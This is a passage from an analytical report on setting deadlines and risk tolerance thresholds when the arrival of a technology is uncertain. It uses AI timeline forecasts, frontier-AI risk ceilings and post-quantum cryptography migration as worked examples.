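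On Kokotajlo's curve, being ready by January 2029 would leave a 28% chance of being late. That suits someone for whom each year of being late is about 2.6 times as bad as a year of being early. If it were nine times as bad, the readiness date would be 2027.

Other fields have used this rule for decades. In a worked example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a shop loses $25 in profit for each Christmas ornament it is short and $15 for each one left over, so it should order enough to have at least a 62.5% (25/40) chance of meeting demand. According to *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015), the same reasoning applies when electricity grid operators decide how much reserve power to hold.

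The planner should ask experts for the specific percentile the plan requires. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, quotes a warning that forecasters who are asked only for their "best prediction" may report a mean, a median, a mode or some other percentile that reflects their own view of which errors are worse. If an expert has already chosen an early date "to be safe", a planner who moves the date earlier again would count that caution twice.

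### When the costs have another shape

The formula assumes that costs grow in proportion to time. It also requires a cap on the cost of being early, because the hypothetical technology has a 10% chance of never arriving, and without a cap every plan would have an infinite expected cost. The table applies this cap at year 20.

The limit does not change the best date if the limit falls later than that date. This follows from a theorem that Gneiting sets out, under which the same percentile remains best if the planner measures both kinds of cost on any time scale that never decreases as time passes. Such a scale can stop at year 20, or it can give distant years less weight, as accountants do when they discount future costs. For most other cost shapes, such as damage that grows with the square of the delay, no single percentile is best for every distribution.

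The calculation changes more if being unprepared on the day of arrival causes a single loss K, whether the planner is a week late or five years late, as when a thief empties an account. Each day of delay then adds the chance that the technology arrives that day, so the planner has to look at the hazard rate. Delay is worthwhile while the yearly hazard is below b/K, and the best date to be ready is when the hazard rises to that level.

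In the invented example, if the loss equals 20 years of early costs, the planner should be ready at about year 2, when the hazard reaches 5% a year. If the loss equals 50 years of early costs, the planner should be ready at year 1. If it equals only 10 years of early costs, the hazard would have to reach 10% a year to justify preparing. It never does, so the planner does better to accept the risk and not prepare.

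When the loss is also irreversible, K may be so large that the best date is the earliest one the organisation can manage. K may also be impossible to estimate. In that case, planners can choose a tolerable probability of being late and use the matching percentile date, but they still have to justify that probability, which is the subject of the next section.

### Subtracting the lead time

The latest start date is the readiness date minus the lead time. Two planners with three-year projects may both hear an expert say "about ten years" and still need different start dates. In the invented example with a ratio of nine, the readiness date is year 3, so the planner should start today. At a ratio of 19, it is year 2.1, so the planner should have started about 11 months ago.

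If the project takes six years and starts today, it has a 29% chance of being late. If the planner can shorten it to four years, the chance falls to 17%. If the planner instead times the six-year project to finish at the median, it can start a little over four years from now, but its chance of being late is 50%.

Lead times are uncertain too, and large projects often overrun. The planner can allow for this by averaging the chance of being late over the possible lead times, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the three-year project has a one-in-four chance of taking six years. Its chance of being late is 10% if it takes three years and 29% if it takes six, so the overall chance is about 15% (0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 29%). To bring that back to 10%, the planner would have had to start about ten months ago.

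### When the start date has already passed

A planner who needs a six-year project ready by year 3 should have started it three years ago. Expected cost keeps rising after the best start date, so if the project is still worth doing, the planner should start at once. Waiting another year would raise the chance of being late from 29% to 35%. There is little point in paying for a better forecast to decide when to start unless it could plausibly move the 10th percentile date beyond year 6.

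The project is still useful if it starts late. The invented technology has a 61% chance of arriving after year 6, when the protection would be working. Even if it arrives in year 5, the organisation is exposed for one year instead of indefinitely. Ord makes a similar argument for writing a book about AI, which takes about five years to have an effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of its value.

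The planner can also pay to finish sooner. With the costs in the table, cutting the project from six years to four lowers the expected cost from €12.3 million to €9.6 million, so the shorter schedule is worth up to about €2.6 million. If the project can't be shortened, the planner can protect the most valuable systems first. If their protection works by year 2, it has only a 4% chance of coming too late, even if the rest takes until year 6. A temporary measure that limits the damage, such as disconnecting a vulnerable system, lowers *a*, which allows a later readiness date.

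A few organisations can try to delay the technology itself. Postponing arrival by three years reduces the chance of being late as much as finishing the project three years sooner, and in the example either would cut it from 29% to 10%. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a proposal from the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies disclose more, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the aim as about a decade of slower, more transparent development in which to work out how to align AI with human intentions. A bank could not impose such a delay, but governments might if they could bind every leading developer to it. They would also have to use the extra time to prepare.

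Some people respond to a late start by planning only for futures in which they can still succeed. The forum post *When you plan according to your AI timelines* proposes planning around the median arrival date among futures in which people eventually build aligned AI, which the author puts at about 30 years away. Part of the reasoning is that in most such futures somebody will have delayed AI's arrival by several years.

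In the invented example, a six-year project can finish in time only if the technology has not arrived by year 6. If the planner considers only those cases, the median arrival moves from year 10 to year 15. Doing so can help the planner decide what the project should contain, because its contents make little difference if it finishes too late. But it is a bad way to set the schedule, because it leaves out the 29% of cases in which the technology arrives by year 6 and a shorter project might have finished first. The later median also makes the schedule look safer than it is.

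### Should the 10% date be the headline?

The strongest public case for using an early percentile date concerns dangerous AI. When many people were emphasising medians in the 2050s, Colbourn (2022) argued in *AGI x-risk timelines* that forecasters should lead with the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, and that people working on safety should treat that year as their deadline. Using an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Colbourn argued that if astronomers saw a 10% chance of aliens landing within 10 to 15 years, humanity would do far more to prepare than it was doing about AI.

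An updated post, *AI Risk timelines* (2026), concluded from a combination of public forecasts that the 10% date was 2026. It called for a global treaty banning superintelligent AI by that deadline.

One critic objected that the forecasts were about the wrong event. A Metaculus question behind them defines "weak AGI" as a single system that can pass a version of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The critic argued that a company could train one model on exactly those tasks without making anything dangerous. Colbourn replied that a unified system that could do all four would implicitly be general. He later accepted that the wording did not rule out such training, but noted that nobody seemed to have done it. The critic suggested forecasting automated AI research directly, since that was the danger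 Colbourn had in mind.

Ord's looser definition has a similar problem, because its rough markers might be reached years apart. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* would give each marker its own distribution. The date by which one marker has a 10% chance of being reached could be a poor deadline for another.

The 10% date can also be hard to determine. In 2022 Colbourn claimed there was a growing consensus that AGI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, and cited an estimate of more than 10% within 14 years. After a commenter objected that this did not support the claim, Colbourn calculated that the estimate implied about 6% or 7% within ten years, and said the difference would hardly change what people should do. That may be true of the decision to start work, but on these figures a difference of three or four percentage points moves the deadline from ten years to 14.

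Another commenter, on the 2026 post, put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 far below 1 in 10,000 and called the forecasts little more than intuition. That criticism is partly fair, because the models depend heavily on judgement. But AI's results in mathematics and software during 2026 make such extreme confidence against AGI by the end of 2035 much harder to defend.

Colbourn is right that the deadline should come from the early tail when being late is much worse than being early, but the choice of 10% is arbitrary. By the percentile formula, 10% is correct only when a year late does nine times as much harm as a year early, and people who fear extinction presumably think the ratio is much higher. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years would justify precautions. A 1% date fits a ratio of 99. In the invented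 example, that date is year 1.1, less than two years before the 10% date, though few forecasters have a record that could show whether events they give a 1% chance happen 1% or 3% of the time. Human extinction would also be a sudden and permanent loss, so the hazard rate is probably a better guide than any fixed percentile.

The main drawback of leading with an early date is false alarms. If forecasters are well calibrated, nine out of ten such dates will pass without the event. Ord expects some forecasters to lose credibility with the public when 2027 passes, because many news reports presented the *AI 2027* scenario as a precise prediction. By early December 2026, Colbourn's deadline had almost passed, and AI researchers disagreed about whether AGI had arrived.

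Lost credibility is part of the harm of being early, so it belongs in b. If it doubles b, a ratio of nine falls to 4.5 and the readiness date in the invented example moves from year 3 to year 4.2. False alarms can therefore justify a somewhat later deadline, but they would have to be as harmful as being late to justify the median. An organisation can also avoid some of the damage by using the early date as its internal deadline and publishing the probability with it, so that readers don't mistake a 10% chance for a prediction.

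### What the median is still good for

The median is the right target when being early and being late cost about the same. For example, a company launching a product that depends on the new technology might lose as much by launching a year too soon as a year too late. If being early is worse, the target should be later than the median. A factory that stands idle until the technology arrives may cost three times as much for each year it is early as for each year it is late. The formula then gives the 75th percentile date, which is year 21.5 in the invented example.

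The median is also useful for summarising how a forecaster's views change. It is less sensitive than the mean to how the forecaster handles very late arrival, and less sensitive than the 5th percentile date to a guess about the shape of the early tail. When the AI Futures Project revises its forecasts, the change in the median shows the direction and rough size of the revision.

Comparing medians is a poor way to judge whether two forecasters would recommend different actions. In a discussion under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader noted that Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's medians had not moved closer together, even though Kokotajlo's was less than two and a half years away. Lifland replied that the ratio between the waiting times was a bad measure of practical disagreement, since medians of one day and ten days would call for much the same action. He considered the gap in years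 an imperfect measure too, because one year matters more when arrival is close than when it is a decade away. A planner with a three-year lead time can avoid both problems by asking each forecaster for the probability of arrival within three years.

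## Setting a risk tolerance threshold

A risk tolerance threshold is the highest probability of being unprepared that a decision-maker will accept. The deadline for being prepared is the date at the matching percentile of the timeline distribution, but the distribution doesn't determine which threshold to choose. A planner can calculate a threshold from costs or adopt one from a field with longer experience. When the possible harm is too large to put a monetary value on, people have proposed limits on the probability of catastrophe instead.

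### Pricing the risk

Suppose a bank can protect a system for €2 million, and would lose €50 million if a code-breaking machine arrived while the system was unprotected. Protection costs €2 million whatever happens. Going without it costs €50 million multiplied by p, the chance that the machine arrives while the bank still uses the system. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when p is above 2/50, or 4%. If C is the cost of protection and L is the loss it prevents, the bank should act when

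p > C/L

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, traces it to work published in 1952 and 1977. The rule explains why two people can respond differently to the same forecast without either being wrong. If there is a 10% chance of frost, a fruit grower with a cost-loss ratio of 5% should cover the crop, while a builder with a ratio of 30% should keep working.

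The probability has to cover the whole period in which the loss could occur. In the invented example, a system that the bank will retire in 18 months has a 2% chance of facing the technology, so protecting it isn't worth €2 million. A system that the bank will keep for three years has a 10% chance, so protecting it is worth the money. The bank can also apply the rule by protecting every system it will still be using at its 4th percentile date, year 1.9. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* describes the same equivalence for rain, where someone with a cost-loss ratio of 10% should act when the 90th percentile of the rainfall forecast is above zero.

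The rule fits a loss that happens once. If the damage grows with every year of delay, the percentile formula from the previous section fits better.

**Partial protection** raises the threshold, because the same money prevents less damage. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) gives the rule as

p > C/(L + C − M)

where M is the total cost if the event happens after the bank has acted, including the cost of acting. If the €2 million prevents only €30 million of the loss, M is 20 + 2, or €22 million, and the threshold is 2/30, or 6.7%.

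A cheap partial measure can also change the decision about full protection. Suppose the bank could spend €0.5 million to prevent half of the €50 million loss, which is worth doing at any probability above 2%. Full protection would then cost another €1.5 million and prevent the other €25 million, so it is worth buying only if the probability is above 6%. The original 4% threshold applies only if the bank must choose between full protection and none.

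**When protection can be delayed**, the comparison is instead between acting now and acting in a year. If protection works immediately, waiting saves a year's interest on €2 million, or about €0.1 million at 5%. With a potential loss of nearly €50 million, that saving justifies waiting only if the chance of the technology arriving during the year is below 0.2%. In the invented example the chance is 0.7%, so the bank should act now.

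Waiting is worth more if the bank might learn that it doesn't need to protect the system. If it has a 50% chance of learning within the year that it can retire the system, waiting saves about €1 million on average. The bank can then accept a 2% chance of the technology arriving during that year, so it should wait. But if protection takes three years to install, waiting a year leaves the system exposed between year 3 and year 4, when the technology has a 6.5% chance of arriving. The expected loss is €3.3 million, more than waiting saves, so the bank should start now even though it might later find the protection unnecessary.

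Kilb, Bienstock and Newman (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization*, describe the same problem for agencies sending relief supplies ahead of a storm. An agency that can deliver within hours can often wait for a better forecast of where the storm will land, but one that needs days may have to send supplies while the forecast is still poor.

Putting a price on outcomes works badly for the worst ones. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for advanced AI, notes that if a system has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite. That makes C/L zero, which justifies any precaution at any cost. This gives no guidance when every option carries some risk of catastrophe. For example, slowing a dangerous technology could itself risk catastrophe if that technology could also prevent a pandemic.

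Putting a finite price on human extinction doesn't help much in setting a threshold. If a planner values each of eight billion lives at $10 million, a $1 trillion precaution against extinction is worthwhile at any probability above about 1 in 80,000. No method of forecasting technology can distinguish that probability from 1 in 8,000.

### Borrowing a number from another field

Some fields settled on acceptable probabilities long ago, and a planner may find it easier to defend one of these than a new number.

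| Convention | Probability | What it is the probability of |
|---|---|---|
| NASA project budgets | 30% | A project exceeding its planned cost or finishing late |
| British limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | A particular person dying from the activity |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | A particular person dying from the activity |
| US aviation | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight-hour | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing |
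| California, 2018, low risk aversion | About 17% | The sea rising above the planned level by a given year |
| California, 2018, medium to high risk aversion | 0.5% | The sea rising above the planned level by a given year |

NASA's general policy is to budget its programmes at a 70% joint confidence level, meaning a 70% chance of meeting both the cost target and the schedule. That leaves a 30% chance of missing at least one. NASA runs many projects, so money left over from one can help cover another, and an overrun rarely threatens the agency itself.

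A bank could sensibly use NASA's 70% level to estimate how long its own encryption project will take. But a 30% tolerance for the technology arriving before the bank is ready is hard to justify. In the invented example, it would put the readiness date at about year 6, which is right only if each year of being late costs about 2.3 times as much as each year of being early.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, sets limits on a person's annual risk of death. It treats 1 in 1,000 as the most a worker should face and 1 in 10,000 as the most an activity should impose on a member of the public. It regards 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports the same maximum and broadly acceptable levels for public risk from British nuclear plants. Between those two levels, an operator has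 to reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth, a principle known as "as low as reasonably practicable".

These limits apply to one person at a time. If everyone in a town of 10,000 people faced a risk at the public limit, one of them would die each year on average, usually in a separate accident. A 1-in-10,000 annual chance of an event that kills the whole town would mean the same risk for each resident and the same average number of deaths. Few people would find the two equally acceptable, because in the second case nobody would be left to recover or learn from the accident.

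The aviation limit of one failure per billion flight hours can be checked because fleets fly so many hours. A fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would average one failure every 20 years at that limit, so accident records can eventually show whether it is being met. An event that happens only once provides no such record.

California's 2018 sea-level guidance is the closest match to timeline planning because it tied the choice of percentile to the consequences of being wrong. Where being wrong would do little harm, as with an unpaved coastal path, planners could use a level that the sea had about a 17% chance of exceeding. For San Francisco in 2100, under high emissions, this was about 1.0 metre. For housing, the guidance suggested a level with a 0.5% chance of being exceeded, or about 2.1 metres. For critical infrastructure, it added an extreme case of about 3.1 metres, without assigning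 it a probability.

In 2024 the state replaced this scheme with five scenarios, from about 0.3 to 2.0 metres by 2100, and planners now choose among them according to how much risk a project can tolerate. The 0.5% level had relied on the far tail of the distribution, which depends heavily on how fast the Antarctic ice sheet might break up. A planner who copies the 2018 scheme for a technology has the same problem, because more serious consequences move the threshold further into the part of the distribution that forecasters know least about.

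European transport regulators use a relative standard, under which a new system must be at least as safe as the existing one. Ziosi and colleagues report that many AI developers similarly judge a model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, which may be the company's previous model or a competitor's. If each model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, risk can grow by a factor of 2.6 over ten generations, even though each increase looks small.

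Experts seem unsure how far AI regulators should borrow risk thresholds from other industries. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 people in 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Support for basing AI risk thresholds on those in other industries averaged 0.61, about the same as for basing them on expert opinion or cost-benefit analysis. But respondents also agreed, with an average of 0.82, that thresholds from other industries may not apply to AI.

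### A ceiling on catastrophe

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk, such as the maximum number of percentage points by which an AI system may raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage. A capability threshold is an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that makes a system too dangerous without further safeguards. They recommend using risk thresholds to decide where to set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for day-to-day decisions.

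AI companies have mostly skipped the first step, even though sixteen of them promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the resulting thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored almost every company below 10% on defining its risk tolerance. Meta scored highest, at 22%, and no company specified both a severity and a probability. xAI came close for misuse, with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, but it didn't state what probability of such an attack would be too high.

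A usable ceiling also has to specify a period, because without one an official can't tell whether "1%" is strict or lax. A 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to 9.6% over ten years, since the chance of avoiding it in all ten years is 0.99 to the power 10. A 1% chance each month adds up to 11.4% in one year.

The planner must also separate the probability of arrival from the probability of harm. Suppose people will accept at most a 1% chance of a disaster caused by a new technology arriving before protection is ready. If an unprepared arrival would lead to disaster one time in four, the tolerable chance of arriving unprepared is 4%, and protection must be ready by year 1.9 in the invented example. If an unprepared arrival would lead to disaster one time in 20, the tolerable chance is 20% and the date is year 4.5. Two planners who agree on the timeline and the acceptable chance of disaster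 can therefore still choose very different dates if they disagree about how likely an unprepared arrival is to lead to disaster.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government could require each leading AI company to keep the existential risk it creates below a level such as 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors with the same access as employees. In the project's worked example, AI would take 18 months at full speed to advance from automating all software engineering to outdoing top experts at almost every mental task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that period. Regulation might cut that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Divided among three companies, 40% comes to roughly 1% per company per month.

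The AI Futures Project itself calls this threshold "enormously high" and compares it with aviation's threshold of one in a billion for a far smaller disaster. The 1% reflects how much risk the forecasters think one country could remove without losing its lead, not how much risk people would accept. It also limits the total risk only if the period is fixed. Three companies running at the ceiling for 18 months would create a 42% chance of catastrophe. If the slowdown stretched the period to 30 months, the chance would rise to 60%.

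A risk ceiling may be impossible to meet in the time available, even if everybody accepts it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines this problem with a mathematical model that caps monthly risk and allows regulation to delay any stage of AI development by at most 12 months, because a rival might catch up during a longer delay. Gan takes the figures of 18 months and 75% from the AI Futures Project's example, so the results show what those judgements imply and are not estimates of the real risk.

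In Gan's model, safety research builds knowledge that makes every later AI system less dangerous. Without that knowledge, the danger from just running the final system would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it almost six times. Even with all of a company's computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes about 17 months in total. Development can last at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can stay under the ceiling and finish within 30 months.

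Gan also finds a plan that satisfies both when productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The company does only safety research for a year, then follows its original development path and puts its spare computing power into safety. At 69%, the total chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed example. This is far below what the monthly ceiling would allow, because the monthly risk reaches the ceiling only at the very end. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

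Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so a regulator who promised to meet both limits would be guessing. Gan also chose the ceiling, about 1.6% per company per month, so that meeting it would take exactly the 12 months of permitted delay. As in the AI Futures Project's example, the ceiling is based on what seems achievable.

### Who may accept the risk

The bank's 4% threshold is based only on its own losses. If its customers would lose another €150 million, the total loss is €200 million and the threshold falls to 1%. A bank that calculates its own threshold will therefore take too much risk unless the law makes it pay for its customers' losses or its managers choose to include them.

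A company could not compensate the public for a catastrophe that killed most of it, which is a strong argument against letting the companies that profit from a technology decide how much danger is acceptable. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a think-tank report, found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries, and that developers then have to show that their products are safe enough.

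*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for certifying AI systems, argues that neither engineers nor companies certifying themselves can settle the acceptable failure rate. It calls for the public to deliberate first and for standards bodies to then turn the agreed rates into technical rules. No major jurisdiction had begun this process for high-risk AI when the paper appeared. It adds that AI is entering work such as emergency response, where people used to rely on instinct. Society has never agreed on an acceptable failure rate for such work, and no accident records exist to derive one from.

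Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts, who mostly rejected leaving the decision to AI companies (a score of −1.43) and leaned against leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). Input from the general public scored lower (0.66), and some respondents doubted that the public knows enough to contribute usefully.

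Doubts about non-specialists' judgement apply more to estimating a risk than to deciding whether to bear it. Someone who can't judge when a quantum computer will arrive can still say whether a 5% chance of losing their savings is acceptable. Specialists could reasonably estimate the probabilities and the costs of reducing them, while people who represent those at risk choose the threshold. The two tasks overlap, since specialists choose which harms to estimate. National panels also leave out people in other countries, who would bear much of the risk from a global catastrophe.

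### When the probabilities are too soft

Critics of risk thresholds argue that forecasters don't know these probabilities well enough to make a limit enforceable. Distinguishing a true probability of 5% from one of 15% takes about 200 independent forecasts, and AI takeovers can't be observed that many times. A company whose estimated risk is 1.3% a month will look for assumptions that lower the estimate to 0.9%, and an assessor may be unable to prove those assumptions wrong.

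Many of the surveyed experts shared this worry. They agreed that reliable ways of estimating AI risk are lacking (average score 1.23) and that companies may play down risks to stay under a threshold (1.44). They were split or neutral on whether exceeding a threshold should automatically block a system's release, with an average score of zero. The AI Futures Project adds that a hostile government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked.

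One answer is to regulate something easier to observe than the probability of human extinction. Several companies already use capability triggers, which require action when an AI system passes a stated test. Anthropic, for example, has one for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project also suggests rules about inputs. A government could require companies to use 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, or let them use only AI models at least nine months old in AI research, an age that an auditor can check.

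These rules still depend on a judgement about probability, made when someone chose the test or the nine months. If that judgement was poor, the rule can be easy to enforce and still offer little protection. Ziosi and colleagues note that capability thresholds often leave out the circumstances that turn an ability into harm, such as the number of attackers and the quality of defences. Capability thresholds are also poorly suited to harms that don't show up in performance tests, such as violations of fundamental rights.

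Koessler and colleagues' compromise seems better than either kind of threshold alone, because it keeps the uncertain probability out of daily enforcement but requires someone to write it down when the trigger is designed. Companies may be hard to persuade. In the survey, respondents outside the private sector mildly agreed that capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds (0.70), while private-sector respondents were neutral (−0.08).

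A planner can also work with a range of probabilities. Suppose experts' estimates of the chance that the technology arrives during a system's life range from 2% to 10%. A bank with a 1% threshold should protect the system, and one with a 20% threshold should not, whichever expert is right. The disagreement matters only to a bank whose threshold lies inside the range, such as the one with the 4% threshold. That bank could average the estimates or look for evidence that narrows the range. It could also act on the highest estimate, but then the most pessimistic expert would decide every case.

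Using two risk thresholds can be easier than using one. Under the British system, a risk clearly above the upper limit must be reduced, one clearly below the lower limit needs no further action, and the large gap between the limits leaves room for uncertainty. The surveyed experts supported setting an upper limit (1.25) and a lower limit (0.91) for AI, and adding further safeguards for risks between them unless the cost is grossly disproportionate (0.90).

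### Deciding without probabilities

If the range is too wide to be useful, a planner can choose a plan without probabilities. Kilb and colleagues recommend robust optimisation when planners can't justify reliable probabilities or want protection against the worst case. The planner lists the possible situations and picks the plan whose worst result is least bad.

The most the bank can lose is €50 million without protection and the price of the protection with it. If the bank compares only these worst cases, protection is worth buying at any price below €50 million, even if the technology has a one-in-a-million chance of arriving.

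Minimax regret is less extreme. Regret is how much worse a plan turns out than the plan the planner would have chosen knowing what was coming. The planner finds each plan's largest possible regret and chooses the plan with the smallest one.

| | Technology arrives | Technology does not arrive | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect for €2 million | 0 | €2 million | €2 million |
| Do not protect | €48 million | 0 | €48 million |

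Minimax regret favours protection here, as it would at any price below €25 million, half of the possible loss. The cost-loss rule gives the same price limit when the probability of arrival is 50%. So in a choice between two plans with two possible outcomes, a planner who uses minimax regret to avoid guessing a probability acts as if it were 50%.

The same thing happens with readiness dates. In the previous section's example, each early year costs €1 million, each late year costs €9 million, and the planner stops counting at year 20. If the bank plans to be ready in year s, its regret is largest either if the technology arrives immediately, at €9 million times s, or if it has not arrived by year 20, at €1 million times (20 − s). The two amounts are equal when s is 2, so year 2 is the minimax-regret date. This is close to the year 3 given by the invented expert's distribution, but it depends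 on where the planner stops counting. Stopping at year 40 would move the minimax-regret date to year 4, even with no change in the technology.

Minimax regret is more useful when a planner has to choose one rule for many possible situations and can't rank them by probability. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies it in another model with most of the same starting figures. A regulator must fix how an AI company divides its computing power among developing stronger AI, safety research and serving customers before anyone knows how safety research works. The regulator also limits how much service customers may lose.

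Gan considers 13 possibilities, called technologies. In some, safety research is unproductive or teaches little about more advanced systems. In others, danger continues after development ends, or safety research also makes AI more capable. The regret of a fixed division of computing power is the extra chance of catastrophe compared with the division the regulator would have chosen with full knowledge. The regulator picks the division with the smallest maximum regret across the technologies.

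In the ten technologies where safety research doesn't make AI more capable, the chosen rule's regret, or how much worse it does than the fully informed choice, is at most 0.28 percentage points. In the others, regret is larger and reaches 5.9 points in Gan's main case. If safety research also speeds up development, more of it fits within the limits on delay and lost services, so a fully informed regulator would have required more. Finding out whether this happens would remove the 5.9 points of regret, while finding out whether safety research is unproductive would leave it unchanged, so an experiment on the first question is more valuable to this regulator.

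A plan can have low regret and still be very risky. If danger continues after development ends, the chosen rule in Gan's main case leaves a 99.25% chance of catastrophe, yet its regret is at most 0.15 points because every fixed rule that Gan tested within the same limits on delay and lost services would have done almost as badly. A regulator in that situation would need to loosen those limits, but minimax regret would not show this because it only compares plans that the limits allow.

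## Case: replacing encryption before it can be broken

The bank in the earlier examples had to protect its systems before a code-breaking machine arrived. Real banks, governments and websites face the same problem with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open network. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. In RSA, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. Elliptic-curve systems use a different calculation and much shorter keys.

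A CRQC could quickly reverse both calculations by running an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Ciphers such as AES, where both sides already share a key, are in much less danger. Valsorda (2026) argues in *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* that these ciphers need no change.

Post-quantum cryptography, the replacement for RSA and elliptic curves, runs on ordinary computers and relies on problems that Shor's algorithm doesn't solve. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures.

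### Messages and signatures have different deadlines

An attacker can record an encrypted message today and decrypt it once a CRQC exists. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) calls this a "harvest-now-decrypt-later" attack. Encrypting later messages more strongly does not protect a copy the attacker already holds, so the deadline for protecting a message can fall many years before a CRQC exists.

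A digital signature proves who sent something, such as a software update or a web page. An attacker with a CRQC could work out the sender's private key and forge new signatures, but couldn't use them to change logins that had already happened. Signatures therefore have to resist a CRQC only from the day one exists.

The work on signatures is also much less advanced than the work on encryption. Goldberg and Voci (2026), in *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*, report that over two-thirds of browser traffic to Cloudflare's network already has post-quantum encryption. Browsers rely on certificate authorities to vouch for a website's identity by signing its certificate, but no publicly trusted authority yet issues post-quantum certificates, according to Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*.

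The size of post-quantum signatures is one obstacle. Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms* lists 2,420 bytes for the smallest kind of ML-DSA signature and 64 for a common elliptic-curve one. Engineers designed many internet protocols assuming that signatures would be small.

### Mosca's inequality as a probability

Michele Mosca, who co-writes the annual survey on when a CRQC might arrive, gave planners a simple rule. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the number of years that migration to new encryption takes, and z the number of years until a CRQC arrives. Some data will be exposed if

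x + y > z

Nobody knows z, so a planner can't check the inequality directly. But the chance that it holds is the cumulative probability of arrival within x + y years. If r is the planner's risk tolerance threshold, the planner should act when

F(x + y) > r

Suppose migration takes seven years and the data must then stay secret for eight, a total of 15 years. In the 2025 survey, the experts' averaged answers gave a 51–70% chance of a CRQC within that time, far above the hypothetical bank's 4% threshold.

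The 15-year sum applies only to data sent just before migration ends. A message sent at the end of year 7 has to stay secret until year 15, but one sent today only until year 8.

| Message sent | Must stay secret until | Chance of a CRQC by then (2025 survey) |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Year 8 | Below 28–49% |
| End of year 2 | Year 10 | 28–49% |
| End of year 7, just before migration ends | Year 15 | 51–70% |

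Migration can't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded, but finishing it sooner reduces how many more vulnerable messages the organisation sends. Finishing in two years instead of seven would protect five years of messages, each of which would otherwise have a chance of exposure between the values in the last two rows.

The planner can also migrate systems in order of how long their data must stay secret. Medical records must stay secret for decades, but a one-time password only for a minute, so the systems that carry medical records should switch first even if they are harder to change.

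The table's time periods start in 2025, when the experts answered the survey. An organisation that begins a seven-year migration at the end of 2026 will send its last vulnerable messages at the end of 2033, and those messages will have to stay secret until the end of 2041. The survey's 15-year figure only covers the period to 2040, so it slightly understates this organisation's risk.

In another respect, the figures overstate the exposure. A message is exposed only if somebody recorded it and thinks it worth decrypting. The first quantum computers able to break current encryption may also be slow. Valsorda describes one design that might break one key a month. Modern connections generally use a new key each time, so the owner of a slow machine would have to choose a few conversations to decrypt out of billions.

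### The same sum for signatures

For most signatures x is zero, because a signature used to log in needs no protection afterwards. The sum is then the seven years of migration. The 2025 survey has no seven-year question, but the seven-year probability must be below the survey's ten-year range of 28–49%. A straight line between the 2024 edition's five-year and ten-year averages gives about 11–22% for year 7. That is still several times the bank's threshold, so the bank should start on both jobs now.

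A slow CRQC would also threaten signatures more than messages. Its owner could take a month to break one certificate authority's key and then impersonate any website that browsers trust that authority to certify.

Some signatures have a long x because a manufacturer builds an unchangeable key into a car or a satellite to check software updates, and the key has to be safe for as long as the device is in service. If the manufacturer takes two years to change its production line and each device is in service for 15 years, the risk to the last vulnerable device depends on the chance that a quantum computer able to break the key arrives within 17 years. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December 2026 that buying equipment without post-quantum protection could leave lasting weaknesses and force costly replacements. The Free Press Journal's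 *AI Fear* reports that new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

### How the deadlines moved

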